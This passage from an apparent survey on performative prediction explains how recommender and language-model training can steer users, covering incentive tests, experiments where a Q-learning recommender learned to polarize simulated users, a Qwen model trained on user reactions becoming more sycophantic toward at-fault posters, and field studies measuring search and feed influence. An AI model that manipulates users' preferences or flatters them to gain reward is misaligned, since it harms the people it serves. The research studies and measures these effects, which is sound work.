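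The formula doesn't help much without a comparison group, because a single stream of data from one deployed model fits many combinations of α_t and P_t. Lee and Zrnic don't estimate α_t. They choose its values themselves to study how retraining behaves, in experiments that simulate strategic borrowers using credit records for 30,000 people. The formula also assumes that the two influences mix without interacting. If an election made readers more responsive to recommendations, the outside change and the steering couldn't be cleanly separated.

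Keeping the old model running is better than switching back to it after a year. In the basic theory, the distribution depends only on the model currently deployed, so redeploying φ would immediately restore D(φ). But real readers who left may not come back, and those who stayed will have spent a year with the new system, so the saved data may be the only remaining record of the old audience.

### When logged data can identify the effect

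Sometimes an evaluator starts work after the system has been running and has only its logs. Whether the evaluator can determine the predictions' effects from those logs depends mainly on how the system made the predictions.

Suppose a lender's model always predicts a default risk of 2x, where x is some measure of debt, and borrowers do default at that rate. Perhaps the predictions had no effect and debt alone explains the defaults. Or perhaps debt accounts for a rate of x, and the high interest charged because of a high predicted risk adds half that risk, which is another x. Both explanations fit every record perfectly, but they imply different results if the lender halved its predictions and charged accordingly. The default rate would stay the same under the first explanation and fall by a quarter under the second.

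*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If a person's recorded features completely determine the model's prediction, the logs contain only one prediction for each combination of features. Without further assumptions, no amount of such data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. The paper identifies three situations in which logs can be enough to separate them, provided the operator saved the predictions along with the features and outcomes.

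The safest way to separate the two effects is to use randomness in the predictions. If the system adds noise to its predictions, perhaps to protect privacy, then similar people receive different predictions and an evaluator can compare their outcomes. The comparison is valid only for predictions within the range the noise covered. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the same principle in a test that assigns predictions at random and checks whether the outcomes differ, using a standard statistical test such as chi-squared. Deliberate randomization has drawbacks. A lender, for example, would have to set interest rates by lottery, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note is ruled out by regulation.

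A cutoff can also help show whether a label affects outcomes. Where schools offer extra help to students whose graduation forecast falls below a cutoff, as in Wisconsin, students just above and just below it should be nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be evidence of an effect. Extending this evidence to students far from the cutoff requires assuming that the effect of the label simply adds to the effect of everything else.

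In the third situation, the model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes, so its predictions leave a recognizable trace. Say that default risk rises in a straight line with debt, but the model's predictions follow a curve. Any matching curve in the outcomes must then have come from the predictions. This works only if the evaluator is right about the straight line, which they can't confirm from the logs. In simulations based on census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that including past predictions as an input improved forecasts of outcomes under a new model when one of the three situations applied, but made them worse when none did.

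All of this assumes that predictions change what people do, but not who they are or whether they show up. That may be reasonable for a lender with a steady pool of applicants, but it is a serious limitation for a news site, where much of the steering gain may come from readers leaving. Those readers disappear from the logs, so even a careful analysis of the remaining readers' clicks will not include them.

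Knowing the form of the effect in advance can make up for a lack of data. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) considers predictions that change the probability of an outcome according to a known linear rule. Suppose an app's warning of heavy traffic is known to halve the chance of heavy traffic on that road. If the chance was 60 percent, it will be 30 percent after a warning, and an evaluator can work out the app's error rate before anyone uses it. The paper shows how to use such a rule to estimate performative risk from old data alone, and extends the method to rules that are known only approximately. It also proves that learning from such data is impossible if users could react in any way at all. Evaluators usually need an earlier experiment to find the rule, such as the halving in this example.

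### A changed yardstick

Every term in the split uses the same loss function, the rule for scoring each case. Performative prediction lets the model affect the data but, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, keeps the rest of the standard theory, including a fixed loss function. The split therefore has no term for a change in how cases are scored.

Suppose that during the year the site stopped counting clicks that lasted less than two seconds, and that this change to the error formula alone lowered the new model's reported error rate from 0.22 to 0.19. Using 0.19 in the table would give a steering gain of 0.17 instead of 0.14, though the extra 0.03 does not come from any change in readers. Analysts can avoid this mistake by computing every error rate with the formula in the original task record and listing the effect of the new formula separately.

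The split also depends on where the standard enters the calculation. If the system predicts readers' ratings and readers come to expect less, their ratings will change, and the split will count that change as steering. If the standard is built into the scoring program, a change to it can look like an improvement in the model. If editors' idea of a good recommendation has changed since launch, only a review against the front pages in the task record can show it.

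## Testing a learner before it is deployed

Splitting a gain into learning and steering requires data from users who have used the new model for some time. Before launch there are no such users, so an evaluator has to ask whether the training process would learn to change users. Krueger and colleagues divide that question into three. An incentive is **present** if acting on it would raise the score. It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner would come to act on it at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training. The learner **pursues** the incentive if it does act on it at above-chance levels.

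A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. Training on the current click alone keeps this incentive hidden from the recommender, but developers may reveal it if they add a process that compares versions of the recommender over a month. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which stories drive people away, or because better predictions raise its score more.

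If a recommender doesn't change its readers during a test, that may be because its training could never teach it to, or because the model was too small or the training too short. In the second case, a bigger model, or one trained for longer, could change them under the same metric.

### Finding an incentive on a diagram

An evaluator can look for incentives that exist before training begins. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) does this with a **causal influence diagram**, a graph that shows which variables affect which. Squares stand for decisions, circles for features of the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one variable affects another, and a dashed arrow from a variable to a decision means the system has that variable's value when it decides.

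A naive diagram of a recommender contains only what the system records. The recommendation A affects the recorded state S, such as recent clicks, and S determines the reward R. Kasirzadeh and Evans show what this omits with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob saw friends in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, but Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram needs another variable, θ, for interests that the clicks don't show. Since reading can change those interests, there is now a second route from recommendation to reward:

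A_x → θ_{x+1} → S_{x+2} → R_{x+1}

When a variable lies on a path from a system's decision to its reward, the system has an **instrumental control incentive** on that variable, meaning that it could affect its reward through it. The system can gain from this only if moving the variable in some direction raises the expected reward. If all interests were equally profitable, the path through θ would still exist, but the system couldn't use it to increase its expected reward.

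The diagram is most useful for ruling out incentives, because there is no incentive without a path. It doesn't show how large an incentive is, and its conclusions are reliable only if its arrows are correct. The naive diagram, for example, would have wrongly ruled out an incentive in the recommender.

### Two unit tests

Whether a learner would find such a route depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. The tests date from 2020 and use tiny learners (in the second, the whole policy is a single number), so the results are evidence about types of training, not about any current product.

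In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is exactly zero and easy to predict.

Predicting c instead of 0 for y₂ raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to 1 + c². A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error in the current round but reduces it by σ² in the next. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average total error of 2 per round, and one that always predicts just over 0.5 has about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5 for y₂. Ordinary gradient descent should pass, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current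 error and doesn't take into account how the prediction changes the next round's data.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
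| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. If the agent values the next round's reward at γ times the current one, cooperating is the better choice only when γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the agent should always defect, and it passes the test if it does.

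Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it benefits the agent only in the next round. An agent that cooperates must therefore have been trained in a way that somehow rewarded long-range effects it was supposed to ignore. The same training could lead a recommender to accept lower accuracy today to make its audience easier to predict tomorrow.

### Which training methods fail

Learners with plain training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added **population-based training**, a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. This process trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20 percent with copies of the highest-scoring 20 percent and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The metric stayed the same and each learner still trained only on its current reward,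 but the learners often failed when populations were large and intervals were short.

One reason is that the outer process scores learners at the end of each interval, when an earlier act of cooperation has already benefited the learner. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate, which the outer process then copies.

That can't explain why learners also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues describe a case in which five agents all cooperate. One switches to defecting and gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the outer process copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the copy gets 1/2 because the last move in its environment was cooperation, while the original gets −1/2 because the last move in its environment was its own defection. The copy now has the best score and the original has the worst, so the process overwrites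 the original with the copy. This repeats indefinitely, and the other three agents keep cooperating.

Defection fails to spread in this case because an agent's last move usually resembles its current one. A further experiment tested whether that correlation was enough by itself, using Q-learning with no outer process and γ still at zero. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. If past moves were evenly split between cooperation and defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move gets most of its experience from two cells of the table, where repeated defection earns −1/2 and repeated cooperation earns 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

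That figure overstates how often Q-learning fails. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 agents failed by learning to cooperate most of the time, and only because the researchers had given each agent one artificial memory of an unrewarding defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. Still, the failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, so setting γ to zero does not guarantee that a learner will ignore its effects on the future.

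### Context swapping and a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues propose a fix called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy, a rival. Context swapping reduced failures on both unit tests to nearly the level of plain training, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

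The fix did not work on a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The more users like the top article, the more loyal they become to the site, and their interest in the article's topic always grows. Every recommender changes its audience under these rules, so the experiment could show only whether population-based training made the change larger or faster.

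It raised accuracy sooner, shifted users' interests and the mix of users faster, and left interests further from where they had started. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Adding context swapping made no significant difference to the shift. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site become so different that the best recommendation in one is wrong for another.

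Population-based training produced more shift than plain training only in recommenders with accuracy above about 60 percent. Below that, it produced less. The threshold is specific to this simulation, and the results held only if the user types started out roughly equal in number and loyalty changed faster than interests. Still, the pattern suggests that a weak prototype could pass a test that the finished system would fail.

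### User tampering

Unlike Krueger and colleagues' learners, which were supposed to ignore the future, many recommenders are supposed to plan for it, since operators use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over weeks or months. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term **user tampering** for such a system manipulating users' opinions to increase engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can gain reward by changing users' preferences (θ). A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. An evaluator with a simulator could test this directly by switching off that effect, retraining the system, and comparing the recommendations.

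In their own simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to 75 percent. This simplifies an effect that some studies of social media have found.

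With a left-wing user, a recommender trained by Q-learning spent about the first quarter of the sequence identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it offered mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. It then offered left-wing articles to the user, who had by then become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not in its training.

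Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learning recommender learned to polarize its users each time they retrained it, even though manipulation added very little reward. They compared it with a crude recommender that chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and this collected a similar total reward. A tester therefore can't conclude that a learner won't manipulate users because doing so would add little reward.

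### A language model trained on simulated users

These older experiments used lookup tables and small networks. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, ran a similar test on a language model. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with users simulated by another language model, and the users' emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model wasn't told which ones. The researchers kept the reward the same and varied only the share of such users, from zero to 50 percent.

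The researchers then showed the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left that figure at 34 to 36 percent. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

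The model could still tell at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it had become more willing to side with all of them. Explicitly asking to be told if they were wrong barely protected people. The rate at which the model sided with them rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those who made no request. When users' goals were visible in training, the model learned to side with users who wanted validation almost every time, whether or not they were at fault. Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 in models trained on user feedback.

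The information available to the learner in training thus determined which way of pleasing users it found. The simulated users' goals never changed, so this is evidence that the system changed its own standard of judgment, not that it steered people. The result also suggests that off-the-shelf tests can miss such a change. The trained Qwen models scored within about four points of the original on a standard sycophancy benchmark, and their scores on an emotional intelligence benchmark showed no relation to the share of validation-seekers.

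### Forecasting shifts from logs

A test with invented users can show what a learner might do, but a site's operator would rather know what a new recommender would do to the site's own readers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to learn readers' reactions from logs in three steps:

1. Collect histories that record each list of items a user saw and which item the user chose.
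2. Train a neural network to estimate the user's preferences from the history so far. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so training checks whether the estimate, combined with an assumed rule for how people choose, predicts the user's next choice.
3. Let the new recommender produce a list for a simulated user, draw a choice, add it to the history, estimate the preferences again, and repeat.

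The evaluator then has to decide whether the forecast shift is objectionable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They have designers list some **safe shifts**, meaning changes they trust, and flag whatever departs from them. One candidate is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is what they call natural preference shifts, the way preferences would move if the recommender chose items at random. They measure the departure as

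D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[ x_t^π · u_t^π − x_t^π · u_t^safe ]

Here π is the recommender, x_t^π is the item the user chooses at time t, u_t^π is the user's preferences at that time under π, and u_t^safe is what those preferences would have been under a safe shift. Items and preferences are both lists of numbers. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives the user's engagement with the item. The formula measures how much more engaging the chosen items are to users whose preferences the recommender has shaped than the same items would have been to those users after a safe shift.

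Suppose the two entries stand for politics and gardening, and a user picks a purely political item, (1, 0). If the user's preferences are now (0.9, 0.1) but would have been (0.3, 0.7) under the safe shift, that choice adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to the total. The total can be negative, so it isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever preferences they expect the site to satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices less random, which created an incentive for a recommender to push users toward them. The table shows average total engagement, scored with three sets of preferences.

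| Recommender | Preferences it induced | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalized for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the penalized recommender does best. The myopic one is 40 percent worse than the penalized one, and the long-horizon one is 35 percent worse than the myopic one. Ordinary engagement, in the first column, gives the opposite ranking. The penalized recommender's first place is unsurprising, because its training objective weighted the same three quantities equally. The comparison between the other two is more informative, because neither was trained on the sum.

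The figures in the table rely on complete knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no real operator has. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, it still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized long-horizon one, but its estimate of the gap between them was quite inaccurate. For a long-horizon recommender trained inside the learned simulator, the model estimated an engagement of 6.49, and the true value was 6.40. When the same recommender was scored with the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, the estimate was 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. Carroll and colleagues suggest that checking a model's predictions of behaviour can give confidence in its forecasts of preferences, but their model predicted engagement almost perfectly and still missed much of the harm, which suggests that such a check can be too easy to pass.

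### How far to trust simulated users

In a hand-built environment, the modeller decides how people react. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) makes this choice explicit by writing each new preference as the old one plus γ · f(preference, item) plus noise, where the modeller supplies f. One option is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had used it, right-wing articles would have made left-wing users view the right more favourably, and the strategy their recommender learned would have backfired. Their result shows that a learner can find and use a weakness that the researchers built into its simulated users.

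Learning the reactions from logs avoids this problem, but the model then has to predict responses to lists of items unlike any in its data. Data from many different past recommenders should help. Some industry evidence suggests that simulators can work for new policies. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, describe a Google simulator that reliably predicted how new ways of learning newcomers' tastes would perform on YouTube Music. However, it predicted the platform's key metrics, not changes in what people liked. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) concludes that the effect of recommendations on preferences remains unclear, even for algorithms that learn preference dynamics from data.

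Real logs may also lack the data the method needs. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news app's records from January to June 2026. The recommendation logs don't cover every item that users saw, and the user table keeps only each person's current preference settings. An operator who wants to forecast shifts should start saving complete lists of the items shown and dated preference changes long before the forecast is due.

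In 2026, researchers have been using language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) builds each simulated user from a real person's interaction records, lets that user's preferences evolve, and retrains the recommender on the simulated choices. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against a learned simulator of engagement. It attributes 48 percent of the simulator's errors to chance or to circumstances missing from the data, and describes the simulator as a useful proxy, not an oracle. The recommender beat its rivals over ten rounds, but the results were scored with the same simulator used to train it.

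A language model that stands in for a user in these tests has to change its mind about as much as a person would. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured how well language models predict such changes. In the study, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as encouraging dependence or selling something. The models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for roughly 9 to 25 percent of the variation, and some models consistently predicted too much or too little change. Automated manipulation detectors gave ratings that did not track how far people's beliefs had moved, so screening a system's messages for manipulative tactics is no substitute for measuring its effect on people.

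### The choice of baseline

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would still need to choose a baseline for the new recommender. If they use users' initial preferences, every change looks suspect, including changes people would have made anyway. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep its users the same. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see and absorb everything available, but nobody can collect such data.

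Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to estimate how preferences would shift naturally, but random recommendations also influence users. In their simulation, users who saw random items drifted toward the opposite region of preferences from the one the long-horizon recommender favoured. On a site whose archive is mostly celebrity gossip, the "natural" shift would be whatever results from seeing mostly gossip. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will sometimes penalize a harmless recommender. An evaluator can at least report each baseline separately. In the simulation, the long-horizon recommender ranked last and the penalized one first on both baselines.

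Records of how people change over time could improve the baseline. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data on 160 people whose preferences researchers tracked for 13 weeks around planned life events. An evaluator could check a model of preference change against this data before trusting its forecasts. *HorizonBench* also tested 25 leading language models on simulated users whose preferences had changed over months of conversation. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain, even when the user had expressed it shortly before the test. If language models make the same mistake when they simulate users, they may understate how much a recommender would change real people.

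## Measuring a deployed system's influence on its users

Once a system is running, an evaluator can stop simulating shifts in preferences and compare people who use it with similar people who don't. The quantity to estimate is **performative power**, the largest average change in people's outcomes that an operator can cause by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

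P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) · Σ_{u ∈ U} E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

Here U is the set of people, |U| is the number of people, and F is the set of changes the operator could make. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now and z_f(u) is what they would do after change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The symbol sup (supremum) gives the largest average effect of any change in F.

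The evaluator must choose U, F and z. For a news site, U might be the readers and z the minutes they spend on political stories each week. U could also be the writers, with z describing their headlines. A figure for performative power means little without these choices, because an operator may have a lot of power over what people click tonight and very little over how they vote.

Nobody can try every change in F, but since P is the largest average effect, it is at least as large as the effect of any change that someone has tried. If one redesign makes each reader spend six more minutes on politics, P is at least six minutes. P may also be higher than the measured effect because experiments usually compare group averages, whereas P averages the size of each person's change. If a redesign adds ten minutes for half the readers and removes ten for the other half, the group average stays the same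 even though every reader's time has changed by ten minutes.

Experiments give only lower limits on an operator's power, P, so a large measured effect shows that the operator has power, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Low power would be reassuring, because Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained only on existing data has a performative risk at most 4·L·P above the lowest possible, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, an operator that deliberately steered its users could reduce its average loss by at most 0.04. An evaluator needs an upper limit on P to use this result.

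Power also isn't the same as harm, because an operator may never use the power it has, or may use it to do something its users want.

### Rearranging search results

The influence of an item's position on a page is convenient to measure because the same item can appear in different positions. Search engines rank advertisements by a score, and when two scores are nearly tied, which advertisement gets the top slot is close to random. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam used such near-ties in 2015 to estimate that an advertisement gets 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the first slot than in the second.

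Hardt and colleagues treat each search as a separate viewer and conclude that P is at least 0.0048, or one extra click in about 208 searches. The average advertisement in the second slot gets 0.02326 clicks per showing, so the top slot increases clicks by 0.0048 / 0.02326, or 21 percent.

That estimate relied on positions the search engine had chosen. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) made their own changes to the results, without access to the search engine's code. Their browser extension, Powermeter, hid each page of Google or Bing results for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some searches kept the normal order. In others, the extension swapped two of the top three results or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. It remembered each assignment, so a person who reloaded a page or repeated a search saw the same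 arrangement.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks with the extension installed. The researchers dropped each person's first four days, when people might have been self-conscious, along with clicks on pages the extension couldn't read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43 percent to 24 percent, a 44 percent drop. (The paper's introduction gives the drop as 42 percent, but the click rates in its results section imply 44.) Moving it down two places lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, or 63 percent. On Bing, moving the first result down one place reduced its click rate by 53 percent, though this estimate is based on only about one percent of the data.

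The largest figure, a 66 percent drop in clicks on the first result, combines the effects of moving that result down one place and showing advertisements and shopping boxes. Powermeter couldn't add advertisements to a page, so the researchers used pages with the advertisements and shopping boxes hidden as the baseline. Only 3.2 percent of the recorded events involved a search with a shopping box, so this estimate comes from fewer than 2,000 clicks split among several arrangements.

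The researchers had contacted the 85 participants personally rather than sampling the public. However, the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the British market, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to this group.

In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks. If a search engine's ranking were judged by clicks, each of these orders would therefore have seemed roughly correct, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. But the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the results that replaced it there. Clicks depended on both a result's relevance and its position.

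Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service over rivals. The researchers show how an investigator could use their figures in such a case. Suppose a rival gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, and 70 percent of those come while it ranks first or second. If demotion reduces its clicks by 66 percent when it ranks first and by somewhat less when it ranks second, the average loss is about 53 percent. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the rival's traffic.

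In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used the same approach to study the AI-written summaries that Google places on many results pages. They recruited 1,065 Americans for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, an extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap.

Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to outside sites an average of 0.38 times, 38 percent less than the average of 0.61 for people whose summaries the extension had removed. The two groups behaved alike on the remaining searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, so the summaries are the likely cause. Across all searches, this implies a loss of roughly 15 percent of clicks to outside sites. People searched just as often with the summaries as without, and were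 no more satisfied.

### When one person's treatment affects another

Estimating performative power from such experiments requires assuming **no interference**, which means that the treatment one unit receives doesn't affect the outcome for another. In Powermeter, the unit is a single search. If people who had seen several rearranged pages began to distrust the top result, their later searches would no longer give a fair comparison. The researchers kept their changes small for this reason. They knew that an earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results.

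Assuming no interference is reasonable for a swap that nobody notices, but much less so for a change that affects everyone for years. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an operator shows large performative power by applying its action to the whole population at once. People may then learn to scroll past the first result, which would make the eventual effect smaller than the experiment suggested, or a demoted shop may go out of business, which would make the effect larger.

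The influence of social media feeds is even harder to measure, because users also influence one another. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that a new feed algorithm changes how people interact as well as what each of them sees. If the new feed makes someone angrier, their friends will read angrier posts, including friends whom the experimenters assigned to the old feed. This shrinks the difference between the groups, even though the new feed has affected both.

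Popularity rankings have a similar problem, since early users' clicks determine what later users see. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining personalization with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarized and their reading more extreme. To detect such an effect, an experimenter has to give a whole group of users its own ranking, because users influence one another through the ranking.

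Interference can also occur between companies. Hardt and colleagues analyse an idealized market in which each person picks one of C identical firms at random. One firm's new algorithm reaches only 1/C of the population, so each firm's power approaches zero as C grows. But if the firms act together, their combined power equals a monopoly's. If ten news apps adopt much the same recommender, a holdout experiment at one of them will detect little influence, partly because the people in the holdout also read the other nine.

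### Choosing a comparison group

An operator can control who gets a new system and when, so an evaluator can choose from four main designs. A **holdout** is a group, place or period deliberately left without the system for comparison.

| Design | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User holdout: randomly chosen people keep the old system for a few weeks | Low. Engineers run two systems for a short time. | Slow changes, and any influence that passes between users or through the people who supply the content |
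| Regional or staggered rollout: whole regions get the system at different times | Some regions wait, and estimates are noisy because there are few regions. | Adaptation by suppliers who serve every region. Local events can look like effects, and the comparison ends when the last region joins. |
| Frozen panel: researchers follow a fixed set of people from before launch, including those who quit | Recruitment, payments and repeated surveys | Newcomers. Without a comparison group, it can't separate the system's influence from outside change. |
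| Long-run holdout: randomly chosen people keep the old system for a year or more | Engineers maintain an outdated system, and the people on it may get worse service. | Anything that reaches both groups, such as a changed supply of stories |

Regional designs can produce very noisy estimates. People in the same town resemble one another and share the same local news, so each extra person adds little information. If a town has m participants and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated people. Suppose a site tests its recommender in 20 towns with 5,000 readers each, and ρ is only 0.01. The multiplier is about 51, so an average over the 100,000 readers is only as precise as one over fewer than 2,000 unrelated readers.

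Evaluators can also study a rollout they didn't randomize. In 2026, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied Google's AI summaries by comparing traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, which the American launch presumably hadn't affected. As Agarwal and Sen note, such a comparison can't rule out some other event that affected English readers at the same time, but it does cover the launch as it really happened, to everyone at once.

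Holdouts also fail when participants leave or get around their assigned condition. Agarwal and Sen redirected all of a third group's searches to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many participants uninstalled the study's browser extension or used another extension to get around it. Those who remained were probably unusual, so the researchers treat that group's results as exploratory. An evaluator should count departures in each group before comparing the groups' behaviour, especially since departures may be part of the steering gain.

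Industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a changed feed, so a two-week holdout may capture only their first reaction. In a longer test, the old model must stay frozen. If it keeps retraining on everybody's clicks, it will learn from users whom the new model has changed, and the two systems will become more alike.

Because no design in the table covers everything, the news site could sensibly combine a one-year holdout of individual readers, a panel recruited before launch so that readers who leave are still counted, and a staggered launch across regions if it has enough of them. If the regional comparison shows a much larger effect than the individual one, readers or local writers are probably spreading the influence to others.

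### Do feeds change attitudes?

Some studies of feeds measure only what people see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of real Twitter users. The algorithm concentrated exposure on fewer accounts, especially that of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. Paying for verification did not affect an account's visibility. In another Twitter audit, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected both kinds of feed from the same users and found that the algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side. The political posts it recommended left readers angry or sad.

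These audits show that the algorithm changes the content of the feed, but not whether it changes the reader. Experiments that tested for effects on readers have had mixed results. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users by restoring chronological order, removing reshared posts, or showing less from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

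Experiments on YouTube's recommendations have found similar results. Liu and colleagues, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), built a copy of the site with real videos and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on their policy views. But the exposure was short, and people may behave differently on a site they visit for a study.

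In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues found that reordering posts on X (formerly Twitter) changed how users felt about the opposing party. For ten days, their browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder.

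The largest test of this kind is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which used a browser extension to change Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their usual feeds, and the researchers randomly divided the rest among five alternative algorithms. One promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

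The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other. Across all five algorithms, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the last four decades, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of that widening.

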